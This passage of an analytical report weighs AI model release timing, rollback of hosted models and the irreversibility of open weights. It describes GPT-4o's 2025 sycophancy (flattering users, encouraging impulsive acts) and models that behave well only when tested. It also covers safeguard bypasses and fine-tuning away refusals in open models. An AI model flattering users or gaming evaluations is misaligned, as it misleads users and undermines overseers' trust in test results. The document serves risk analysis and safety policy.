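Comparing one answer from each version is also unreliable, because some differences are due to chance. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) therefore ran each of 900 benchmark questions 50 times on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It cites earlier measurements on open-weight models, in which using a single answer per question missed 42 percent of the questions where performance had reliably changed.

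*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) illustrates the problem on a small scale. It compared Claude versions manually and found several changes in the form of the output, including one model that wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a security test. The study suggests that Anthropic may have made a change that users couldn't see. With so few attempts, ordinary variation between answers could explain the difference just as well.

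The damage an update does depends partly on how the developer produces the new version. *ReCatcher* (2025) compared Python programs written by nine model versions. Merging a model with one not specialized in programming worsened some measures, such as logical correctness, by up to 18 percent.

These rates measure how much one update broke, so they aren't comparable with the share of Firefox changes that added a fault.

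### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and reversed the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said the users' clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer.

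Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good, and the small number of users who then tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests that could affect the launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off," but their concerns were more about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

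The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid adding new faults.

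The faulty version was in full use for about four days, much less than the 87 days that urgent patches to installed software typically take. OpenAI could act this quickly because it had an acceptable earlier version to restore. Training the fault out would have taken much longer, and a company whose earlier versions all had the same fault would have had no acceptable version to restore. The rollback also couldn't help anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

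The small trial didn't reveal the fault, but the general release did within two days. OpenAI's account doesn't fully explain why. One likely reason is that the trial relied on overall measures such as clicks and preferences, while the full release also produced detailed complaints from people who had noticed what the model was doing. A larger trial wouldn't necessarily have helped if OpenAI had still relied on whether users liked the answers.

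OpenAI then changed its process. It added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behavior, such as dishonesty or a bad personality, could now block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to run an optional early trial for users willing to give detailed feedback. The company concluded that no launch is really small, and planned to announce even minor updates along with their known limitations.

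### When users don't want the new version

Four months later, in August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored the older model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some of them needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, two weeks after announcing the date.

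By then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could still be about 100,000 people. Some of them objected to safeguards in the newer models that discouraged close relationships with the chatbot. Others tried to train a substitute using the original model, which was still available to programmers.

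*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Users described work that depended on the model, and many paying customers objected to losing the right to choose their own tools. About 27 percent of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 6 percent expressed both attachment and practical dependence.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger set of posts. About 30 percent were about people's experiences with GPT-4o or their view of how OpenAI had behaved. Others were about notice periods, the pace of the retirement and whether the replacement was ready. Both studies drew on people who were already campaigning, so they can't show how most users felt.

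The users may also be wrong about what they lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, disputes the claim that GPT-4o's successors had less empathy. It repeats one researcher's warning that attachment to a model can itself be a safety problem, because a model that is very good at responding to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

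OpenAI said it retired the model to concentrate on the ones that most people used, and didn't present the retirement as a repair. But the case shows how long replacement can take even when the developer controls every copy. Restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o took a day, while retiring the model from ChatGPT took six months from the first attempt. A developer trying to remove a fault that users like could meet the same resistance.

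### When businesses need a fixed version

A business may spend months adjusting its instructions and software to one model. An update that improves the model for most people can still break that business's product, and the business may not notice until its customers complain. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* therefore recommends using a *pinned* version, which stays the same until the business chooses to switch. Before switching, the business should run its own tests on the new version.

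Developers partly accommodate this. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available to businesses that accessed it through their own software. It also lets organizations use some older models for a limited time while they adapt their work (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*), and it gave ChatGPT's business customers six extra days with GPT-5 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

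Pinned versions bring back the problem of patch uptake. For a hosted service, the share of copies that get a patch in time, a, is 1 only when everyone uses the same version. If a quarter of all use stays on older versions that still have the fault, a is 0.75. The developer can at least see who is using which version and set a date to switch off the old ones. It can also put a filter in front of all its versions at once, so filters are useful for urgent repairs even though they leave the fault in place.

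### Which assumptions hold

| Assumption in the patching model | Does it hold for a hosted AI model? |
|---|---|
| Sending out a repair costs almost nothing per user | Yes, although training and testing a new version can be expensive |
| The seller can keep testing after release | Yes |
| The seller can restore an earlier version | Yes, if it has kept an acceptable one |
| A repair reaches every user at once | Only if no customers stay on older versions |
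| The seller hears about a fault when a user meets it | Only for faults that users notice and dislike |
| Fewer faults found in testing means fewer faults left | Less reliably, because models can recognize tests |
| A repair removes the fault completely | Often not |
| A repair rarely breaks anything else | Not for further training |

A developer can allow for some of this in the release calculation. Suppose that further training removes 80 percent of the faults it targets, and 90 percent of use moves promptly to the new version. The effective value of a is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. In the worked example, the best release date moves from 11.7 to 14.8, and patches save the developer about 15 percent of its costs instead of 29 percent.

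A model's awareness that it is being tested can be treated as a lower λ, the rate at which testers find faults. If it halves λ from 0.10 to 0.05, the best release date moves from 11.7 to 14.1, even when every repair works perfectly. But the developer has to know that λ has fallen, and testers may find few faults either because the model has few or because it behaves well only in tests.

Neither adjustment covers a fault that users like or can't see, because the formula counts each fault once, while such a fault keeps causing failures until someone looks for it. Being able to update the model in a day is then a weak reason to release early. The developer needs a test that measures the behavior directly, as OpenAI now has for sycophancy, and someone with the authority to delay the release when experienced testers disagree with the quantitative results.

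## Deciding whether to release model weights that cannot be recalled

When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version in about a day. About three months later, the company published gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, and it cannot roll back the copies people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) draws this contrast and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month. If that model had turned out to be as sycophantic as the faulty GPT-4o, OpenAI could only have published a better version and asked people to switch.

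### What the developer gives up

A developer that hosts a model can always publish its weights later, but it can't take them back once they are published. Removing the file from a download site makes it harder to find, but every existing copy still works. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it. Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, produced the framework together. When many companies build products on the same open model, a flaw in it can appear in all of those products, and nobody can fix them all at once.

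The developer also can't see how people use the released model. A company that hosts a model can look for signs of abuse and close accounts. When people run a copy on their own computers, the developer gets no record of what they do, and may never hear about a failure or about someone who caused one on purpose.

Most of the safeguards also depend on the developer's control of the model. The filters around a hosted model are part of the service, so anyone who runs their own copy can leave them out. The model's own refusals come from training, and further training can undo them, even by accident when a business trains the model on its own harmless material. Removing them deliberately takes some skill, but one capable team can do it and publish the altered copy for everyone else. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of such altered text models already exist.

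The developer of a hosted model can update its safeguards when someone gets past them. In 2026, a technique for bypassing Claude Fable 5's safeguards prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic brought the model back with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish such a filter, but the people it is meant to stop won't install it.

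### The worked example without patches

In the worked example, a seller that can't issue patches should release at period 18.6 rather than at 11.7, the date for a seller that can. The later date is the natural starting point for open weights. If a developer released open weights at 11.7 because that date suits its hosted models, and nobody installed its repairs, its costs would be about 20 percent higher than if it had waited until 18.6.

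The comparison is loose, though, because some people do install repairs. A hospital that uses an open model to summarize patients' notes will switch to a version that doesn't invent drug doses, but a criminal who uses the model to attack computers will keep the version that helps. If half of the field-failure cost comes from users who switch promptly, patches can prevent half of it, and the best release date is 16.5, as in the earlier patch-uptake table.

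The formula also assumes that testers can repair whatever they find before release. If they find that a model can help someone make a weapon, the developer can train it to refuse, but a user can then train the refusal away. Suppose H is the expected harm from misuse that the developer's repairs can't prevent. The total cost becomes

Cost = v·R + w·n(R) + g(R) + H

If H stays the same however long the developer waits, the best date is still 18.6, even if H is enormous. By testing longer, the developer learns how large H is but doesn't reduce it. H therefore affects whether to publish at all, which is worthwhile only if the benefits exceed all the costs, including H. Most of H falls on outsiders, so a developer counting only its own costs will ignore most of it.

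### The case for publishing

Anyone can examine published weights, so outside researchers can check a developer's claims about its model. Some research into how models work is impossible without the weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available. Many faults in hosted models stay hidden because users don't notice or don't mind them, and outside researchers are among the few people likely to look for them.

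Users can also repair the model and run it themselves. If a model is poor at a language its developer doesn't care about, people who speak that language can train it further. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company. A security team can use it to search its own systems for faults without depending on a supplier that might block the request.

The supplier also cannot take an open-weight model away. People who lost access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in February 2026 would still have the model if OpenAI had published its weights, and a business that needs a version that doesn't change can keep one for as long as it likes. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread control over AI beyond a few powerful countries and companies.

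How much harm a release adds depends on what people can already get. If an equally capable model is free to download, publishing another gives criminals little they didn't already have. Keeping weights private also doesn't make a model secure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that many companies let customers train their hosted models further. It cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, weakened the safeguards of a model hosted by OpenAI.

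In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at attacking computers. In August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. That autumn, more than a month after the GLM-5.3 release, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, noted that little had visibly changed. He went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April.

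### The replies

People who examine open weights find faults, but they can't repair copies whose owners don't want the repair. Their findings help honest users and help the developer improve its next model, but attackers can search the same weights for faults.

The experiment with the hosted model shows that a company can be careless with its training service. But the company can still inspect the examples customers send, refuse some of them, and close the service as a last resort.

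Measuring a model's harm against what is already available can miss a large increase that builds up in small steps. Suppose ten developers, one after another, publish models that are each 5 percent more dangerous than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release changed very little, yet the tenth model is 63 percent more dangerous than the one available before the first release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the total increase as well as each step.

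Lambert wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) at the end of October, after the PHP emergency and other serious faults. He largely stands by his earlier argument but is nervous about it, and he doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes the software industry will have to make. Two months without a disaster is weak evidence for his argument, since the weights will still be available in two years.

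Some of the harm from open-weight models has already happened. The August attack on print-management software used an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Improving those image models later does not take the altered copies away from the people who use them.

Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. This is notable because a company that publishes its weights helped write the framework. Tse and colleagues also think open models can help defenders enough for this threshold to rise over time.

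### Testing the most dangerous version

A developer that can't repair a model after release can at least find out beforehand what an attacker could turn it into, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether someone could train the model to reach the level of danger that the company labels High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

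Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all at OpenAI, describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with considerable expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to remove nearly all of the model's refusals without making it less capable. Then they trained it to be as good as possible at biology and at attacking computers.

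OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had rated below High. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. In computer security, training on 264 practice challenges made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and the company released its weights.

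The comparison with other open models was probably unfair to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the others in the same way. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. The practice challenges contained no real, previously unknown security faults, the model had only simple tools, and the team didn't try adding back the biology texts that OpenAI had left out of the original training.

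Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open model whose developer reported tests like these before release. The results also go out of date quickly. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Those attacks were different from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but few people would now judge what an open model can do to a network by gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

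### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. Preventing the model from learning the dangerous material is more durable, because an attacker would have to teach the material to the model.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested data filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used keywords, and in some cases a second AI model, to find and remove texts related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did about as well on unrelated subjects as one trained on unfiltered data.

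The team then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. That was more than ten times as much training as the best methods applied after a model's original training could withstand.

The attack, though, would cost only about $100, since it took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours, at an assumed price of $3 each. A million dollars would buy nearly ten thousand times as much computing time. So filtering might stop an amateur but only delay the well-funded attacker that OpenAI had in mind.

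Filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it, for example by including a scientific paper with the question. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes such text, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that filtering. They found no clear difference in biology performance, possibly because half of a very large collection is still enough to learn from.

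Casper and colleagues conclude from several such experiments that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science. It does little to stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests, since these are tendencies more than knowledge. Nobody yet knows how well it would work for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. This is a serious gap because GLM-5.3 has caused the most concern in security.

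### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Researchers have also tried to change a finished model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. The table compares how much hostile training different safeguards have withstood, using figures from Casper and colleagues and from O'Brien and colleagues.

| Safeguard | Hostile training it withstood |
|---|---|
| Typical safety training, or training a model to "unlearn" a subject | Dozens of steps |
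| The best methods applied to a finished model, when other researchers attacked them | Several hundred steps |
| Filtered training data, in models with 6.9 billion weights | Up to 10,000 steps |

The inventors of these methods often report much better results than those in the second row. Casper and colleagues count only attacks by other people, who have less reason than the inventors to stop early. Methods that hold up longer tend to make the model worse at everything else. Unlearning may also hide knowledge without removing it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back.

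Results from different teams are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open models, some of them with added defenses. A common test will make it harder for a developer to test a safeguard only against an attack it can resist.

Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of training steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, although collecting the training material might take longer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle course between fully open and fully closed release, calls built-in safeguards promising but at an early stage. A developer deciding today should assume that a determined user can remove any safeguard it adds after training.

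### How far open models trail hosted ones

Hosted models usually reach a given level of ability before open models do, so people have some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives several estimates of how long that warning is.

| Date of estimate | What the tests measured | How far open models trailed |
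|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

The May figure is an average since the start of 2026. Epoch AI compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The later rows cover narrower skills, so they don't show that open models are falling further behind.

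How far open models appear to lag depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Some developers may be training their models, deliberately or not, to do well on questions they can see. The gap can also vary within one field. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, on Z.ai's own figures, the model was slightly better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding security faults but behind both at exploiting them.

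A developer deciding what to publish should therefore look at the gap in the particular dangerous skill that worries it, because an average lag of four months is little help if that gap has already closed.

### What a delay is worth

Anthropic used its lead over open models to let trusted defenders search important software for security faults with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

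That time has to cover installing patches as well as writing them. Organizations take a median of 87 days to install patches for faults that attackers are already using. At that pace, a patch had to be ready within about 56 days of the announcement for half of the installations to be complete when the weights came out.

Z.ai also waited, but only for two weeks. It announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security faults than the company had planned. It wanted to strengthen the safeguards first, and security partners it had chosen examined the model. After the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but others can check the GLM-5.3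 result because the weights are public.

Mozilla publishes the code for some Firefox repairs before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Another six months without an open model of this kind will only postpone the problem unless software makers shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it.

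The release formula can show what preparation is worth. Suppose that each period of waiting reduces H, the expected harm from misuse, by an amount h. The condition for the best release date without patches becomes

w·λ·n(R) + h = v + g′(R)

The best date moves from 18.6 to 23.9 if defenders use the time well and h is 200 (an invented figure), but it stays at 18.6 if nobody prepares, because h is then zero. The additional harm from one developer's release can also fall because another developer has since published something just as dangerous, which raises the release's calculated value without making anyone safer.

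### Old models in a later world

Defenders' preparations can't restore the safeguards of a released model. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that advances in safety don't make earlier models safer, while people keep finding better ways to bypass those models' safeguards. By 2035, someone may find Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards trivial to bypass, and its help with a biological weapon would be as deadly then as now.

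Fable 5.2 is a hosted model, so Anthropic can put newer filters in front of it or switch it off. Mcmurchie in effect acknowledges this by saying that the argument would work just as well with an open equivalent. The risk from open weights accumulates for as long as people use them. If the chance of serious misuse is 1 percent a year, a hosted model that its developer retires after two years carries a total risk of about 2 percent, while open weights that people use for ten years carry a risk of almost 10 percent. If misuse becomes easier each year, the ten-year risk is higher.

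Misusing a released model will probably become easier. Better ways around the safeguards are only a small part of the reason, since the safeguards on open models are already weak. Hardware matters more. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, which keeps most people from running it at home, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best available models within a year.

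How dangerous an old model remains depends on what it can do. A model that is good at attacking 2026 software becomes less useful as people repair or replace that software. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way, so Mcmurchie's argument is strongest for biology. (His other examples, such as an attack that brings down a country's air traffic control, are guesses, as he says himself.)

Publishing a model's weights today limits how much later developers can achieve by being careful. If all developers start filtering dangerous material out of their training data in 2028, the unfiltered models published before then become the easiest way around the new policy. A 2026 model will add nothing for a criminal in 2035 only if developers keep publishing better models with dangerous abilities.

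### Theft and distillation

Hosted models can't always be recalled either, because someone may steal their weights and then have what a developer of open weights gives away. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model only with researchers it had approved, but someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. A theft can be worse than a planned release, because the thief may keep the model secret, giving criminals its abilities without giving researchers and defenders access.

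Distillation lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The company asks the model a great many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The weaker model usually doesn't gain all of the stronger one's skill, and it may not gain the stronger one's safeguards.

Developers try to detect distillation, but this is hard because each question can look ordinary. Toohey (2026), in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*, reports that when Claude Fable 5's filters detected questions about distillation, computer security, biology or chemistry, they passed the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

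A rollback replaces the model that the developer runs, but it has no effect on models that others have trained on the old model's answers. If a developer withdraws a model after two months because it is too good at planning attacks, a competitor that collected the model's answers during that time can keep training on them.

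## Weighing harm that no update can undo

A developer can prevent new failures by withdrawing a hosted model, but can't undo the failures it has already caused. *Irreversible harm* is harm that remains after the seller has repaired the fault that caused it or withdrawn the product. The release formula has no separate term for such harm. Its only measure of harm is w, the cost of a field failure, so it treats a death as a large expense.

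### Repairing, withdrawing and reversing

Repairing a fault, withdrawing a release and reversing the harm are separate abilities, and a seller may have one without the others.

| Case | Can the developer repair the fault? | Can it withdraw the release? | Can anyone reverse the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuit's tax software, 1995 | Yes, with new disks | Not from customers who keep using it | Mostly, by correcting tax returns and paying the penalties |
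| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Partly | Yes, in about a day | Not for everyone who acted on its advice |
| A hosted model that makes sexual images of real people | Partly, with filters and training | Yes | No, because other people can keep copies |
| Open weights that help attackers | Only in copies whose owners switch | No | Depends on the attack |

A patch can prevent only the failures that would come after it. Suppose a fault would cause 100 equally harmful failures over the product's life, and the patch arrives after the tenth. The patch prevents 90 percent of the harm. But if the first failure does nearly all the harm, the same patch prevents almost none of it, however quickly users install it.

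In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* mentions news coverage that linked ChatGPT conversations to violence, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. A lawsuit or a press report doesn't establish that a model caused a death. But OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, a fault that could matter in such cases. The company can work on that fault or withdraw a model that has it, but if the parents' allegation is true, neither step would undo their loss.

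In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing in its Grok chatbot after users had used it to make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. The restriction could stop Grok from making more of these pictures, but it couldn't delete the copies that people had already saved or shared.

### When each failure costs ten times as much

Roy and Bagchi tried field-failure costs only up to 25. The calculation below, which is this report's own, puts much higher costs into their formula and leaves the rest of the worked example unchanged.

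If w is 200 instead of 20, the seller should stop testing when 50/(0.10 × 200) = 2.5 faults remain. With patches, the release condition becomes 5.714·[n(R) − 2.5] = 14R, which holds at R = 26.8. Without patches it becomes 20·n(R) = 50 + 14R, which holds at R = 35.9.

| Cost of a field failure (w) | Release without patches | Release with patches | Faults at release, with patches | Faults that customers find, with patches | Saving from patches |
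|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.6 | 11.7 | 311 | 107 | 29% |
| 200 | 35.9 | 26.8 | 68 | 21 | 28% |
| 2,000 | 55.0 | 44.9 | 11 | 3 | 24% |

Patches remain valuable at every cost in the table, and they still bring release forward by nine or ten periods when failures are expensive. But the cost of a failure affects the release date more than the ability to patch does. A seller with patches and a w of 200 should release at 26.8, later than a seller without patches and a w of 20.

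A seller might release at time 11.7 because that was the right date for its last, less dangerous product. Even if it keeps testing after release until only 2.5 faults remain, its total cost is about 21,400, compared with about 11,800 for the best plan with patches and about 16,300 for releasing at 35.9 and never patching.

The exact dates hold only if the delay cost, 7R², keeps rising in the same way over a much longer wait than Roy and Bagchi considered. If a competitor would take the whole market by period 20, for instance, the seller's own best date could be much earlier, though the harm to everyone else would be the same.

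### Why an average cost can mislead

The formula gives every fault the same cost, so a w of 200 can describe two very different products. In the first, every fault costs 200. In the second, 999 faults cost 20 each and one dangerous fault costs 180,020. The average is 200 in both cases, so the formula gives both products the same release date and the same expected cost of about 11,800.

For the second product, the actual cost will never be close to the average. Customers find about 21 of the 1,000 faults, so the chance that they find the dangerous one is roughly 2 percent. The total cost is about 188,000 if they find it and about 8,000 if they don't. A company that releases hundreds of similar products might reasonably plan around the average, but a company with assets of 50,000 would go bankrupt after one bad release, and other people would bear the losses beyond that amount.

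The result also depends on the dangerous fault being as easy to find as the others. Suppose it takes unusual conditions to trigger, so that testers and users each find it at a tenth of the normal rate. It then has a 76 percent chance of still being in the product at period 26.8, instead of 7 percent. The chance that customers eventually find it before testers do rises from 2 percent to 61 percent, and its expected cost rises from about 3,800 to 110,000. (This keeps the formula's assumption that customers eventually find every remaining fault. If they stop using the product first, the chance is lower.)

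A seller in this position should take the worst failure out of the average and estimate its chance and cost separately. It can then work out which tests would find that fault, and use the formula for ordinary faults. The estimate will be rough, but more useful than an average in which the worst failure is hard to see.

### OpenAI's case for learning by release

Testing can make a product safer before release, but OpenAI argues that a developer also needs to release its models to learn how to make them safe. In this approach, which it calls *iterative deployment*, the company releases a series of gradually more capable models and uses what it learns from each to improve the next.

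OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried about malicious uses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company then expected a sudden jump from AI that solved toy problems to AI that changed the world. If progress works like that, people can prepare only by treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects each model to be one step in a continuous series, so people can learn about the next model from the current one. In this view, it writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

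OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes the worry about GPT-2 as misplaced in retrospect in *Our principles*. But he credits that worry with leading the company to iterative deployment, which he considers one of the most important things it has figured out.

OpenAI expects gradual release to give society time to adapt and to show how people misuse models. It doesn't think developers can predict every problem from theory, and writes that "beyond laboratory experiments, we must test systems in the real world." The GPT-4o update supports this view, since general use quickly revealed the sycophancy that OpenAI's own tests had missed.

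Iterative deployment can begin with a limited group of users. GPT-3 and the InstructGPT models started as private trials, according to OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*. The company also accepts that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits, in which case it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools the model had helped develop. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports that OpenAI promises to be cautious when in doubt and to loosen restrictions only as evidence grows.

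The argument depends on early failures being mild enough to recover from and similar enough to later ones for developers to learn from them. OpenAI qualifies the second condition, saying that lessons from earlier models are useful for later ones but not definitive.

### What learning by release is worth

The economist Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that how quickly to adopt a technology depends on whether people learn about its harms by using it or in some other way. If they can learn only by using it, this generally favors faster adoption, especially when they can reverse the decision.

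The model has two periods, and full adoption brings society a benefit b in each. The technology is harmful with probability μ (mu), in which case full adoption also does damage d in each period. A benefit of 1 in the second period is worth δ (delta) today. The examples use b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, so a harmful technology does three times as much damage as good.

If nobody can learn anything, adoption is worthwhile when b is greater than μd. With these numbers, that means the chance of harm must be below 1/3.

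Now suppose that full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and that society can then give it up. The expected value is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected gain or loss in the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which society gets only if the technology turns out to be safe. The total is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9/3.9 = 49 percent

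At a 40 percent chance of harm, for example, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.54 in the second. The initial expected loss is worth accepting because society can keep the technology if it works and drop it if it doesn't.

(Gans's 2024 draft prints the bottom of this fraction as d − δb, which would raise the limit to 90 percent. The draft's own algebra gives d + δb. Anyone who wants to use the formula should check it in the published article.)

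### When society cannot reverse adoption

Gans also considers adoption that nobody can reverse. For example, schools might reorganize their teaching around a technology and be unable to go back. In such cases, it may be best to introduce the technology to only part of society at first.

Let x be the share that adopts in the first period. Gans assumes that a harmful technology reveals itself with probability x, so wider use makes a warning more likely. If there is no warning, everyone adopts in the second period. The expected value is

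(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)·x(1 − x)

The first part is what society would expect if it learned nothing. The second is the value of a warning. With probability μx, the technology is harmful and society finds out in time. The share that hasn't adopted yet, 1 − x, then avoids a net loss of d − b. The second part is zero if nobody adopts at first, because there is no warning, and also if everybody does, because nobody is left to protect.

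The value is highest when

x = ½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)]

At a 25 percent chance of harm, this gives 0.5 + 0.25/0.9, or about 78 percent. Full adoption in the first period is best only when the formula gives 1 or more, which requires

μ ≤ b / [(1 + δ)d − δb] = 1/4.8 = 21 percent

The draft also contains a different formula for x, which would make full adoption optimal at 25 percent. That formula doesn't follow from the expected value above.

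At a 25 percent chance of harm, the exact starting share makes a fairly small difference. Starting with 78 percent of society has an expected value of 0.497, compared with 0.475 for starting with everyone. Trying the technology can be worthwhile even when the expected harm is larger than the expected benefit. Here, when the chance of harm is between 33 and 37 percent, a first step of 40 to 50 percent of society is still better than never adopting. Above 37 percent, never adopting is better.

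### When the damage continues after withdrawal

In Gans's "reversible" case, society can stop using the technology and prevent *further* damage, but the damage from the first period remains. Some harm also continues after withdrawal, as when people keep sharing an intimate image or criminals keep using stolen data.

The author's own variant of the model adds this. Suppose that a harmful technology does damage d in the first period, and that the same damage continues in the second even though society has withdrawn it. Continuing to use it would add fresh damage, so withdrawal is still the right decision. Full adoption in the first period now has an expected value of

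b − μd + δ[(1 − μ)b − μd]

and is better than never adopting only if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb + δd) = 1.9/6.6 = 29 percent

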